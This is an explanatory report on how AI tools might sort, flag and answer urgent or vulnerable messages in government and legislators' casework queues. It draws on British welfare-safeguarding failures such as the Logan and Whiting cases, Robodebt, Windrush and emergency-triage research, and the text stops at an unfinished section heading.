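# How an AI should handle urgent and vulnerable requests in high-volume casework queues

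## Casework queues and the messages that cannot wait

Casework is the handling of individual people's requests for help with a public service or a legal problem, such as a missing benefit payment or a visa application that has been pending for a year. Benefit departments and immigration authorities do casework on claims they decide, while legislators' offices and advice charities take a person's problem to the body that decides it, or explain how to. The messages an office must read, sort and answer form its casework queue, and usually more arrive than the staff can handle at once. Most can wait, but a few come from people who are suicidal, who have bailiffs due within days, or whose right to appeal against a refusal is about to expire. Artificial intelligence now does some of the sorting and answering, and the hard part is deciding what it should do with these urgent messages.

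### Who does the work

The Congressional Research Service's *Casework in Congressional Offices* (2021) describes casework in the United States. A constituent asks a member of Congress to trace a misdirected benefit payment, help with a form, or get a federal agency to reconsider a decision. A caseworker on the member's staff gathers the facts and documents, obtains the signed privacy waiver that the agency needs before it can share the person's records, and contacts the agency's liaison office. The caseworker may ask for a status report, urge prompt consideration or call for reconsideration, but the agency makes the decision. Every member employs caseworkers, according to *Agency Management of Congressional Constituent Service Inquiries*, from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. The agencies they contact most include those for veterans, tax, social security and immigration.

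British MPs do much the same job, but there is less agreement about what it should involve. In *Casework Crisis*, Alice Lilly describes MPs' offices that have become the first and last resort for people whom other services have failed, partly because the state is a confusing patchwork and everyone knows that they have an MP. Much of the casework they receive is the responsibility of a council or another body. Advice charities help many of the same people. Citizens Advice, the largest British network, reports in *All our impact* that it gave one-to-one advice to 2.4 million people in England and Wales in 2025–26, and that the people it helps have an average of six interrelated problems. A message that starts with rent may therefore well involve other problems too.

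### Volume and strain

Nobody keeps a reliable count of legislators' casework. The best recent American evidence comes from the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit led by former congressional staff. Its 2026 report, based on four years of research, described casework as close to a "boiling point", according to Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says*. In an informal POPVOX survey from 2024, House offices reported weekly averages of 10 to 51 new cases and 6 to 50 closed, while Senate offices reported 40 to 325 new and 20 to 220 closed. Both ends of each range are lower for closed cases than for new ones, which is consistent with a growing backlog, though an informal survey can't establish one. Anne Meeker, a former caseworker who led POPVOX's casework programme, said in October that constituent demand was higher than ever, according to Federal News Network's *Citizen reports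 of problems with government programs can reveal larger issues* (2026).

Lilly collected similar figures in Britain. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, opened about 40 new cases a month when he entered Parliament in 2017 and now opens about 150. One staff member's office can receive about 2,000 emails a month, double what she saw in another MP's office in the late 2010s. Another MP, Charlotte Nichols, estimated she can have 400 emails outstanding at any one time. Several MPs posted totals of roughly 7,000 to 11,000 cases for 2025, but politicians publish these totals for voters to read.

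Some of the messages MPs' offices receive come from constituents who are suicidal or about to lose their homes. The charity Rethink Mental Illness surveyed 148 staff from 120 MPs' offices for *The Hidden Mental Health Service* (2026). It found that 88% had dealt with a constituent who expressed suicidal thoughts, and 47% received correspondence about a constituent's mental health every day. Rethink says that its sample is not statistically representative, and staff with harrowing cases had more reason to answer. But a separate survey of 627 MPs' staff had a similar result, with two-thirds saying they receive suicidal calls, as PoliticsHome reported in *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs*. Karen Buck, an inner-London MP for 27 years, recalls in *MPs overwhelmed by casework*, in The House magazine, several thousand housing cases a year, often urgent, with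 possession hearings days away and bailiffs at the door.

The people reading these messages are often new to the work. Of Rethink's respondents, 69% had been in their roles for less than two years, and only 5% thought parliamentary staff get enough training for cases involving mental illness. *You know you're not protected* (Simpson, 2026) reports that MPs' offices lose staff at twice the national average.

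A legislator's office that spots an urgent case still has to send it into somebody else's queue. In *Moulton Leads Letter Demanding Answers on the Backlog at USCIS* (2026), from Congressman Seth Moulton's office, lawmakers put the number of pending cases at the US immigration agency at nearly 12 million. According to a letter published by Representative Foster's office, a caseworker asked the agency for faster handling of an application from someone whose mother had died in a missile strike. The agency's liaison office answered that the case was pending and that the agency was committed to timely processing.

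The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits, aims to answer correspondence within 15 working days. In a written answer published by UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), it acknowledged that volume and complexity had affected its response times to MPs. It had not specifically assessed how those delays affected claimants' finances or mental health, although claimants have died after welfare offices mishandled their cases.

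Advice charities instead ration help by turning people away. Half of the member organisations that answered AdviceUK's 2026 survey had done so in the past year because they lacked capacity. *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), AdviceUK's national poll, found that 31% of people who had sought free advice had at least one problem for which they got no help, had to wait more than a month, or were still waiting.

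AI is probably adding to the load as well. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to the public's use of AI. Nine were in benefits and social protection. In almost all of the 84, people had a language model write the text and then submitted it by hand. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't show that AI caused any of the surges. But if more people use chatbots to write their messages, tone will become a poorer guide to the state they are in.

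### What AI can do in a queue

Six jobs are worth telling apart, because they take different amounts of reading away from staff.

- Sort: the system gives each message a category or a place in the queue. The UK Parliament's digital service is working with MPs on ways to filter and prioritise casework, according to a Commons exchange of February 2026 in Hansard, the official record. A person still reads everything, provided the queue clears. Where it never clears, a place near the bottom is not very different from the bin.
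- Flag: the system adds a mark that tells staff a message or a person may need faster or different handling. The UK benefit department already scans incoming post for signs of risk. A person still reads every message, but automation bias can thin the reading out. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without checking, so that an unflagged message gets a glance.
- Summarise: staff read a short version. Some MPs have piloted Microsoft's Copilot assistant for this, and the UK's health and parliamentary ombudsman allows for summaries of complaints in PHSO's *AI ethics & transparency policy* (2026). Whether anyone opens the original depends on the office.
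- Draft: the system writes a reply for a person to approve. Mike Reader, an MP who gets over 500 emails a week, defends using ChatGPT for casework as long as a human has the final say on what goes out, as PoliticsHome reported in *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*. That condition covers the outgoing text. Someone can approve a perfectly good letter about rent without having seen the last line of the message it answers.
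- Reply: the system answers by itself, and no person need read the message first. Another MP, Mark Sewards, launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents, then added safeguards after journalists drew odd responses from it. The mildest form is a holding reply, which confirms receipt, gives the next step and its timing, and lists emergency contacts without deciding anything. It should include safety-netting: telling the person what to do, and whom to contact, if things get worse or nobody answers.
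- Act: the system changes something, such as an address or an application. Estonia's Bürokratt, a network of government chatbots, lets people apply for permits and renew identity cards through one chat window, as Wilson (2025) told a congressional subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*. Here too the request can go through with no person reading it.

A person still reads every message only when AI is limited to flagging messages or to sorting a queue that staff clear. The guidance to MPs on AI relies on having "a human in the loop", but a caseworker who approves drafts from summaries is in the loop and may never see the original message. The products on offer don't favour the safer uses either. Chi Onwurah, another MP, complained in Hansard's *Technology* that Copilot kept offering to write emails to her constituents, which she did not want, and would not help her manage her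 inbox.

Any of the six can also stop before finishing and hand the message to a person. Escalation means passing a case to someone in a named role who must act on it within a set time. Abstention means that the system passes the message to a person without giving its own judgment, because it cannot judge reliably.

### Urgency, vulnerability and deadlines

An urgent request is a message for which a late response would cause serious harm or the loss of a right. A legal deadline can make a message urgent even if its wording doesn't mention the deadline. A vulnerable person is someone more easily harmed by delay, error or ordinary procedures because of health, abuse, poverty, language or circumstances. Vulnerability affects how staff should handle any message from that person, even a routine one.

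Offices tend to run these together, and three invented messages show why that goes wrong. Message A reaches a benefit office:

> Hello, my housing payment went down by £42 this month and my landlord wants the difference. Is this right or is it a mistake? I've got the letters here somewhere. Sorry to bother you with it. It won't be anyone's problem for much longer.

By topic this is a routine rent query. The last sentence may mean that the sender is moving out, or it may mean that the sender is thinking of suicide, and the text alone doesn't settle which. Message B goes to an MP's office:

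> I hope you are well. I would be grateful for an update on my application. I attach the last letter I received. I know how busy you must be, so please don't treat this as urgent.

The attached letter is a refusal, dated some weeks ago, and the period for appealing against it is still running. B is urgent by definition, since a late answer could cost the sender a right, but a reader finds that out only by opening the attachment and counting days. The sender's own view of the matter is wrong. Message C arrives through an online benefit account:

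> Please change the address on my claim to the one below. Could you confirm when it's done? Thanks.

The sender of C has left an abusive partner who may still be able to read the account. Her message doesn't show this, though an earlier note on her file might. C could perhaps wait a few days, but the ordinary procedure is dangerous because a confirmation that displays the new address would reveal to the partner where she lives. An office with a single "priority" mark would move C up the queue and send that confirmation sooner.

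The benefit department's written answer has the same gap. The MP had asked about vulnerable claimants, and the department pointed to hotlines that can speed up urgent cases "where there is evidence of immediate need or risk". Neither B nor C gives such evidence explicitly, and A gives it only at the end.

### Counting what a system catches and misses

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 20 of them truly urgent, and a system flags 60. The counts are invented.

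| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not urgent | 44 | 936 | 980 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are urgent, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of urgent messages that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly urgent, here 16 of 60, or about 27%. The four missed messages are under-triaged, meaning they are given a lower urgency than they need. The 44 false alarms are over-triaged, meaning they are given a higher urgency than they need. The system flags a message when its estimated probability of urgency is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold can catch some of the four missed messages, but it also produces more false alarms.

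Plain accuracy is nearly useless here because this system gets 952 of every 1,000 messages right, while one that never flagged anything would get 980 right. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), a study of sorting patients' messages, recommends measuring recall on the urgent cases and the direction of the errors, because under-triage of an emergency is usually the worse mistake.

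Real base rates may be well below 2%, at least for suicidal messages. Rethink's respondents most commonly reported hearing from someone in acute mental distress between once a week and once a month. In an office that gets 2,000 emails a month, that is roughly one to four messages, or 0.2% at most. This estimate is crude, since some of those contacts are phone calls, and including evictions and running appeal periods would raise the total. Precision falls quickly as urgent messages get rarer. With the same recall and false alarm rate as in the table, a base rate of 0.2% would mean staff open about 29 flagged messages for each one that is truly urgent.

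## Where welfare and immigration casework lost urgent cases

The counts above treat an urgent case as caught once somebody flags it, but offices have also lost urgent cases after that point. In several of the best-documented British cases, staff had already recorded the risk, but then nobody passed the warning on or answered it, the next process went ahead without it, or a second reader approved a mistake. An AI that flags messages well would help with only some of these failures.

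### Tamara Logan

Tamara Logan died by suicide in May 2025, after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) cut her benefit. Her DWP file mentioned her history of self-harm and suicidal thoughts. She had received the higher daily living rate of Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. DWP reassessed her in 2025, removed the higher rate and told her by letter, and her mental health then got worse. In *Tamara Logan* (2026), the coroner, Alison Mutch, concluded that the decision was wrong, and that both the decision and the way DWP communicated it contributed significantly to Logan's decline and to the actions that led to her death.

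Mutch raised two concerns with DWP. It had checked the decision before making it final but missed the error. It had also flagged Logan's paperwork to show that she was vulnerable, yet it sent her a standard letter without trying to reduce the risk of her receiving it.

The department replied on 31 March. DWP's *Response to Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) explains, process by process, how a flag on a file can have no effect. DWP has a scheme for its most vulnerable claimants, called advanced customer support, and staff had marked the concern on Logan's file as closed. Case managers should always consult a specialist colleague when a concern is active. They should still consider a closed concern at every stage, but DWP found no evidence that anyone considered Logan's.

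Two procedures might have protected Logan anyway. One sets extra steps for case managers when someone on a higher rate of PIP loses the benefit altogether, and the other requires extra steps before DWP stops any vulnerable person's payments. Neither applied because DWP had reduced her benefit, not stopped it. DWP acknowledged this gap. Debbie Abrahams, who chairs the Commons Work and Pensions Committee, later described the payment as "stopped" in the hearing published as *Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants* (2026). If DWP had stopped it, the extra steps should have applied.

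DWP's computer system automatically sends a letter whenever a decision changes the amount of someone's benefit. The letter is the formal notice of the decision and tells the claimant how to challenge it, so a phone call could only be an addition to it, not a replacement. DWP argued that with thousands of decisions a day, a letter in the claimant's preferred format is the most practical method, though it accepted that this may not be enough for the most vulnerable people. Because Logan's letter went out automatically, no one had occasion to consider how it might affect her.

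It is harder to tell which check failed. In the PIP process, a health professional working for an outside contractor assesses the claimant and writes a report. A DWP case manager then reads the report along with the other evidence and makes the decision. DWP took Mutch's "checking process" to mean this second stage. If that is right, the check was the decision itself, made by a case manager who was supposed to consider more than the assessor's report.

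The two documents also differ on whether the first assessment was correct. The published report by Mutch, the coroner, records evidence that the assessor had carried it out "correctly" and that the check had not picked up the errors. DWP quoted the same sentence but changed the word to "incorrectly", marking the change. DWP's version makes better sense, since a correct assessment would have left no errors for the check to miss, and the department's own review found the contractor's report below the expected standard. The difference matters for preventing a repeat because, if the assessment was sound, the mistake entered when the case manager made the decision, and better assessments would not have stopped it. DWP was also more guarded about the decision itself, calling it "not robust" and writing that it "may have been unjustified", where Mutch called it incorrect.

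After Logan's death, DWP reviewed its written instructions on supporting vulnerable people and judged them robust. It then planned software changes, including a compulsory note whenever staff alter a support marker and a pop-up reminder when they extend the time for returning a PIP form. The reminder would not appear when a case manager cuts an award. DWP is also considering whether to extend the extra steps to award reductions, and is trying out a compulsory call to the claimant earlier in the decision. These two measures come closer to addressing what went wrong.

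A system that read Logan's file for signs of risk would have found signs that staff had already recorded. Later in the process, it could have helped by holding the automatic letter for any claimant with a past or present risk marker until someone had phoned them, though a simple software rule can do that without a language model.

### Messages that staff left or read late

DWP holds an internal process review of a death or serious harm when there is a suggestion that its own conduct contributed, or when an outside inquiry asks it to take part. It keeps the full reviews private but now publishes a line or two about what went wrong in each. DWP's *Advanced Customer Support* covers the 47 reviews completed in 2022–23, and *Advanced Customer Support Learning and improving from serious cases 2023/24* covers 87 more. DWP identified something to learn in 35 of the first group and 68 of the second.

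In at least four of the 2023–24 cases, claimants expressed suicidal thoughts or threatened self-harm and staff did not take the steps they should have. One claimant threatened self-harm in writing, and DWP then decided on a sanction (a benefit cut for breaking a condition of the claim) without considering the person's mental health. Another sent a message saying they were suicidal, and staff neither acted on it properly nor identified the claimant as vulnerable.

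A simple keyword search would probably be enough to find messages like these. But the extracts are too short to show whether nobody opened a message or somebody read it and did not act on it. A flag would help with unopened messages, but it would give no new information to a caseworker who had already read the message.

Part of the problem was that DWP had written its procedures for conversations in person or by phone. Staff are supposed to follow a "Six-Point Plan" when a claimant talks of suicide or self-harm. After one of the 2022–23 cases, DWP agreed to make sure the plan covered threats made in other ways. In another case, the contractor that assesses claimants' health had no instructions for responding when someone wrote that they might harm themselves. Staff could therefore have recognised a written threat but not known what to do next.

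Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, runs through an online account with a message page called the journal. One claimant used it to report that their mental health had deteriorated, and staff were slow to request a safeguarding visit. Another wrote at a weekend and waited until the next working day for an answer. A third asked for support in several messages and got no replies. DWP has since added a notice that staff see journal messages only in office hours. The notice may prompt some people to seek help elsewhere, but a person in crisis on a Saturday still reaches nobody at DWP. Automatic detection of urgent messages could have helped in these cases, provided that someone was on duty to receive the alerts.

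Another problem is that some claimants cannot use the journal. In both years' extracts, DWP kept sending journal messages to someone it knew had trouble getting online. A system that scans incoming messages will miss claimants who have no way to send them.

DWP has surveyed its staff about safeguarding, which means protecting people at risk of abuse, neglect or other harm. Stephen Timms, the minister for social security, read out the main results at a hearing in September, published as the Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding and culture at DWP* (2026). Of the staff who responded, 87% felt confident identifying a concern, 70% said they understood how to escalate one, and 57% said they understood how to document it. Staff were rating their own ability, and DWP has not published the survey in full. Still, they felt surest about identifying concerns, which is the step AI tools usually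 target, and less sure about escalating and documenting them.

### Warnings that went unanswered

Some warnings received by one team never reached another. In one of the 2022–23 cases, Universal Credit staff learned more than once that a claimant's mental health was getting worse. They did not tell the colleagues handling the same person's Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), an older benefit for people too ill to work. Those colleagues might have paid faster had they known. In a 2023–24 case, DWP found that the forms used to report "harmful information" in PIP claims did not trigger any safeguarding action. Another claimant could reach the team handling their case only through a transferred call. If the claimant was not available to take it, the process started again.

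Unreturned calls may be the most common way urgent cases get lost. Benefits and Work's *DWP call back failures lead to claimant deaths* describes an internal DWP document in which a team that listens to samples of calls had found 87 high-risk calls, involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm, that were directly related to a failure to call someone back. Fifteen internal process reviews also involved a missed call-back, and another nine involved a change of address that nobody had acted on. The website's account is second-hand, and the count comes from a sample, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In the 87 calls, the missed call-back seems to have come first. If so, the original request may have looked routine and become urgent because nobody called back, and even a perfect urgency detector could fairly have left it unflagged.

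The MP Rushanara Ali told the September hearing that she had written to DWP on 10, 17 and 20 August about a constituent whose mental state had deteriorated to the point of suicide during a Universal Credit application. She received no substantive reply, and the constituent went into hospital. Ali then wrote to Timms himself and did not believe she had received a substantive answer from him either. Timms apologised and told the Work and Pensions Committee that replies to MPs had taken far too long over the past year, but that the department had largely overcome the problem. Ali's office had noticed the case and sent it to the right department three times, so a better flag at her end would not have helped. If better detection could have helped, it would have been in DWP's correspondence queue, where someone needed to see that all three letters concerned the same person.

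DWP can also refer adults who may be suffering abuse or neglect to local safeguarding bodies. Neil Couling, a director general at DWP, acknowledged that these bodies had been rejecting referrals for lacking the necessary information. In about 1.3 million assessments, the department's health assessors had serious safeguarding concerns around 1,500 times and made 991 referrals to local authorities. DWP does not yet count referrals made by the rest of its staff, so it can't say how many of those were refused or led to help.

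Warning the DWP about an urgent case can be just as difficult. Daphne Hall, of the National Association of Welfare Rights Advisers, said in June that advisers had lost direct access to the department's senior specialists in supporting vulnerable people. Timms says these specialists exist to support the department's own staff and can't be available to every advice organisation. They did receive 6,500 referrals from outside organisations in 2025–26, but an adviser who recognises an emergency may first have to persuade a less specialised member of staff that it is one.

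### Records that the next process ignored

Jodey Whiting died in February 2017, two weeks after the Department for Work and Pensions stopped her Employment and Support Allowance. She had missed a medical assessment she didn't know about because she had not opened the first letter. The first inquest did not consider the department's part in her death. Her mother, Joy Dove, fought for a second inquest, and in June 2025 the coroner found that the withdrawal of benefits had triggered Whiting's suicide. Leigh Day's *Coroner finds stopping benefits triggered the death of Jodey Whiting* (2025), from the family's solicitors, lists what the department had overlooked.

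DWP did not consider Whiting's request for a home assessment or contact her GP as she had asked. When she missed the appointment, staff neither phoned her nor considered a safeguarding visit, although the guidance on vulnerable claimants called for this. They left no notes showing that the people deciding her claim had thought about her mental health. An independent examiner found that DWP had missed five opportunities to do so. DWP's witness told the inquest that the safety net "didn't work" and that the department had been "too process driven".

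Better detection might well have helped Whiting, more than it would have helped Logan. Whiting had serious health problems and had asked for a home visit before she missed her appointment. Even if no single document was alarming, a system that connected the request with the absence could have alerted a caseworker that she probably wasn't refusing to attend. It would have needed the whole file, because the decisive event was a missed appointment and a tool that scored only the newest message would have had little to work with.

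The internal process reviews contain smaller versions of the same failure. In one, staff closed a Universal Credit claim without taking account of vulnerabilities they knew about, which DWP attributed to a one-off error. In another, staff evidently understood that the claimant needed domestic abuse support, but they put the information on the claimant's former joint account instead of the new single claim. The same mistake would endanger the sender of Message C, the invented woman who changed her address after leaving her partner.

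To make its records harder to miss, DWP now shows Universal Credit staff a banner at the top of the screen when someone has additional support needs. Hall welcomed it, but told the Work and Pensions Committee that she had still seen staff ignore a vulnerability marker. Only DWP staff can fill in the banner, and claimants without an adviser may not know it exists. An AI reading incoming messages could help fill empty records by proposing entries for staff to confirm, but staff could still ignore the banner.

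Hall described automated claim reviews in which the claimant has to log on and confirm that nothing has changed. If they don't, the system suspends their money before a person looks at the case. Hall saw this order as the problem, because a missed task can be a sign of illness. The 2023–24 extracts contain an assurance that DWP no longer suspends cases automatically, so either that assurance covered something narrower or the practice has continued in another form.

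### Second checks

A few days after Whiting's death, a letter from DWP finally arrived. The department had reconsidered its decision and upheld it. Her mother appealed, and in early April the department accepted that Whiting had had a good reason for missing the assessment. The facts had not changed since the first reviewer upheld the decision, but a later reviewer could see it was wrong.

Benefit sanctions suggest why this happens. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, described cases from a law centre in which 86% of the people who took a sanction all the way to appeal got it overturned. People with weak cases or little stamina drop out before then, so the figure doesn't show what share of all sanctions are wrong. Selman's explanation is that the official who decides on a sanction never speaks to the claimant, whereas a tribunal judge questions them directly. The official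 relies on the file and on what the claimant's adviser at the jobcentre, called a work coach, chooses to pass on. DWP does ask for the claimant's reasons, but through the journal, where someone in hospital may not see the question.

A second reader who works from the first reader's account will tend to repeat the first reader's mistakes, however careful they are. DWP now has a more senior manager look at a case before it goes for a sanction decision. Couling described this as a backstop, and pointed out that a work coach can frighten someone merely by mentioning a sanction, long before the manager sees the case. A supervisor who reads only an AI's summary before approving a draft will likewise tend to repeat the AI's mistakes.

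### How many cases, and which ones come to light

The Work and Pensions Committee gave its first full account of these failures in *Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants* (2025), after an inquiry that opened in July 2023. DWP had no statutory safeguarding duty. The report's main proposal was a legal duty on DWP to refer vulnerable claimants to agencies with a duty of care, with the Secretary of State accountable, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Select committee calls for statutory duty on DWP to safeguard vulnerable claimants*. The government responded in July 2025 and accepted four of the 21 recommendations. DWP has since set up a safeguarding team, according to Dunton's *DWP creates new safeguarding team following MPs concerns* (2025).

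Nobody knows how many people these failures have harmed. DWP carried out 64 reviews into claimants' deaths between 2016 and 2019, and 140 in the three years to July 2022, according to the Work and Pensions Committee's inquiry page, *Safeguarding vulnerable claimants*. The department launched 59 reviews of all kinds in 2024–25, and Timms put the number at 166 the following year. He and Couling attribute the latest increase to staff being more willing to request reviews. That is plausible, and 71 of the 166 came from outside reviews, but the counts don't show whether harm rose or fell. Coroners don't automatically tell DWP when a claimant dies. According to Couling, there are about 36,000 inquests a year, and coroners had asked the department for evidence in 12 of them.

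An internal process review can't consider anything in a claimant's life that DWP didn't know about, so the published cases lean towards people whose risk was already on record. This makes detection look less important than it probably is. Rick Burgess, who works with disabled people's organisations in Greater Manchester, told the committee that safeguarding reaches only people who have someone to notice them, and that those who died had no one. Logan's case doesn't fit that description, since DWP's own staff had noticed her. But if Burgess is right about the others, the published cases are mostly about the people whose risk was easiest for offices to notice.

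### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a faulty method of calculating welfare debts. From 2015, the government compared the income people on benefits had declared with their annual tax records. Where it had no better information, it spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any mismatch as a debt. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half, averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had truthfully declared nothing. The method was most likely to go wrong for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year.

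The government then left recipients to disprove the debts, often with payslips from years before. A royal commission that reported in 2023 found the scheme unlawful and heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after learning of their alleged debts. A vulnerability flag might have spared some people a letter, but it would have missed anyone who had never told the agency about their health, and the debts would still have been false. An AI sorting the replies could have noticed how many people were sending in payslips that contradicted the same calculation.

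### Detainees and Rule 35

In British immigration detention, the warning about a vulnerable person often comes from a doctor who has met them. That gives the doctor a much better basis for an alert than any software gets from reading an email. Rule 35 of the Detention Centre Rules 2001 provides for doctors in removal centres to identify people whom detention may harm, including torture survivors and people with suicidal intentions. The doctors send a report to the Home Office, which weighs it against immigration control and public protection and decides whether to keep detaining the person.

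David Neal, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the Rule 35 process in 2022 and called it "ineffective", The Independent reported. According to The Justice Gap, a law magazine, he attributed this to a general distrust of what detainees said, delays, inadequate training, a lack of resources and mismanagement. Detainees often did not know that Rule 35 existed or how it could help them.

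Better alerts may not help if caseworkers suspect that detainees exaggerate, because more reports may only confirm the suspicion. Neal's recommendations in ICIBI's *Third annual inspection of ‘Adults at risk in immigration detention’* concentrated on the team that answers Rule 35 reports. He wanted the team to be able to handle sudden peaks in reports, and more of its answers to go through a second quality check. The Home Office disagreed with parts of his report but accepted all ten recommendations at least in part.

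Detainees held in ordinary prisons had even less protection. Neal's previous inspection, as summarised by BID, a charity that helps immigration detainees, found that their case notes were "far sparser" than those of people in removal centres. The usual channels for telling the Home Office about someone's condition, including Rule 35, either didn't apply in prisons or didn't work there. Here the risk did go unnoticed, and software that searched the notes would have found little because nobody had written much in them.

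Later evidence is mixed. A public inquiry reported in 2023 on the mistreatment of detainees at Brook House, a removal centre near Gatwick. IAPDC, the official advisory panel on deaths in custody, warned that many of the problems persisted across immigration detention. More recently, prison inspectors found that the Home Office had in some cases taken little or no account of known vulnerabilities when deciding to detain people, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. The Home Office had assessed 7.6% of the people held there in the six months to August 2025 as being at a higher level of risk, a smaller share than in removal centres, but its assessments did not always reflect people's circumstances. EIN also reported that the inspectors' annual report for 2025–26 called treatment "generally decent" and said conditions had generally improved, though conditions can improve without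 caseworkers reading warnings any sooner.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether they do. *The Home Office's troubling approach to data collection on safeguarding people* (Chambers, 2026) criticises the data that should show the department how its policy on vulnerable detainees is working. The inspector also needs the Home Office's agreement to publish a report. In April a parliamentary committee complained that three inspection reports from 2025 were still unpublished, well past the usual eight weeks, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

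### Windrush

In the Windrush scandal, the Home Office treated lawful residents as illegal immigrants because they couldn't produce the right papers, which in many cases it had never given them. They had lived in Britain for decades, and most were from the Caribbean. People lost jobs, homes and medical treatment, and the Home Office detained some of them or removed them from the country. Wendy Williams's independent *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (2020) concluded that the harm was foreseeable and avoidable, and that officials and ministers had not heeded warnings from inside and outside the department.

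A letter from one of these people could look like any other from an applicant who lacked documents. A caseworker who opened one file at a time would miss the pattern, which was visible only across many letters. AI could plausibly have helped by grouping similar complaints and showing that a surprising number came from pensioners who had arrived as children. Someone with authority would still have had to accept that the rule, not the applicants, was at fault.

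### Failure points

The last row of the table covers cases in which the office's own rule did the damage.

| Where the case was lost | Examples | Would better detection have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed | Whiting's home-visit request and missed appointment; immigration detainees in prisons | Yes for Whiting, if the system read the whole file. Hardly for the prisoners, whose notes were too thin. |
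| Someone noticed but did not pass it on | Universal Credit staff who did not tell the ESA team about a claimant's worsening mental health | No. The first team knew, and the second needed an automatic alert. |
| Someone passed it on and got no proper answer | Ali's letters to DWP; Rule 35 reports | Only in the receiving queue, and only with enough staff there who believed the warning. |
| Staff recorded it and the next process ignored it | Logan's closed marker and automatic letter; the Universal Credit claim closed despite known vulnerabilities | No. The risk was on file. A rule that held the letter or the closure for a person to review might have helped. |
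| A second person checked and missed the error | Logan's PIP decision; the first reconsideration of Whiting's claim | Not detection of urgency. The reviewer needed the original evidence or a conversation with the claimant. |
| The rule itself was wrong | Robodebt; Windrush | Not case by case. Detecting the same complaint across many cases might have exposed the rule sooner. |

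## What clinical triage has learned about sorting by urgency

Hospital emergency departments also receive more people than their staff can see at once, and some will die if they wait their turn. In triage, nurses use written scales to quickly sort patients and decide who goes first. Because hospitals record what happens to each patient afterwards, researchers can check how often the sorting was wrong. Casework offices can rarely do this because they seldom learn what happened to someone whose email they answered late.

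### The Emergency Severity Index

In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which puts patients into five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least). Under the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), a nurse asks four questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? Someone who is unresponsive or has a blocked airway goes straight to level 1, and the nurse stops there.
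2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused or drowsy, or are they in severe pain or distress? A yes to any of these points to level 2. Examples include chest pain that may be a heart attack, a fever in someone having chemotherapy, suicidal thoughts, and domestic violence.
3. How many types of resource will the patient need before staff can admit them or send them home? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. A dozen blood tests count as one type, and an X-ray adds a second.
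4. Are the vital signs abnormal? For an adult, that means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders and may move the patient up.

Someone with a sore ankle who needs only an X-ray is rated level 4. If their pulse is 125, the nurse has to reconsider the rating, because something else may be wrong. The fourth question is meant to catch people who looked fine on the first three, so it can make a patient's rating more urgent, but not less.

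The second question depends most on judgement, and the handbook cites research that put nurses' accuracy on it at about 43%. If nobody knows a confused patient's history, the handbook tells the nurse to assume that the confusion is new and choose level 2. If a patient with a broken wrist rates the pain at ten out of ten, the nurse should believe them and treat the pain straight away, but the patient can still wait for a doctor. In casework, a good holding reply similarly gives a distressed person some help at once, even if the case itself has to wait.

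Nurses have also tended to choose a lower level when beds were short, sometimes under pressure from colleagues. The Emergency Nurses Association considers this dangerous and removed wording from the second question that had encouraged it. A level 2 patient is still at level 2 when no bed is available. An AI scoring casework should likewise score the message and ignore the backlog. Otherwise an office that is too busy to reach its urgent cases will appear to have fewer of them.

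The index sets only the order in which patients are seen. The Manchester, Canadian and Australasian scales also set how long a patient at each level may wait. Casework also needs time limits because an appeal period ends on a fixed date, no matter who is ahead in the queue.

### How often trained nurses get it wrong

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest check on the index. It covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. A panel of emergency doctors and nurses first defined what counted as a mistake at each level, based on the treatment the patient went on to receive. By those definitions, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They rated 28.9% of visits too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough.

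The 3.3% is low mainly because most patients weren't critically ill. Nurses put only 65.9% of the patients who needed critical treatment at level 1 or 2, so they missed about a third. Some of the patients they missed were having strokes or were in septic shock. The 65.9% is a measure of recall, and an office buying an AI should ask for the AI's recall.

Sax and colleagues judged the nurses in hindsight, so a patient whose alarming symptoms proved harmless could count as over-triaged even if the nurse was right to worry. Results also depend heavily on how over- and under-triage are defined. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* assesses the triage of 145 heart and lung patients by whether they ended up in critical care. By that measure, the index over-triaged 65.5% of patients and under-triaged 1.3%. Neither study tested the index's current fifth version on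 a large scale.

The mistakes affected some groups more than others. After adjusting for vital signs, medical history and hospital, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients, and Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women. People taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk. The researchers suggest flagging such drugs to the triage nurse, who has little time to look through records. Casework software could similarly show an old note about abuse when a routine request arrives.

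### Why trauma services accept false alarms

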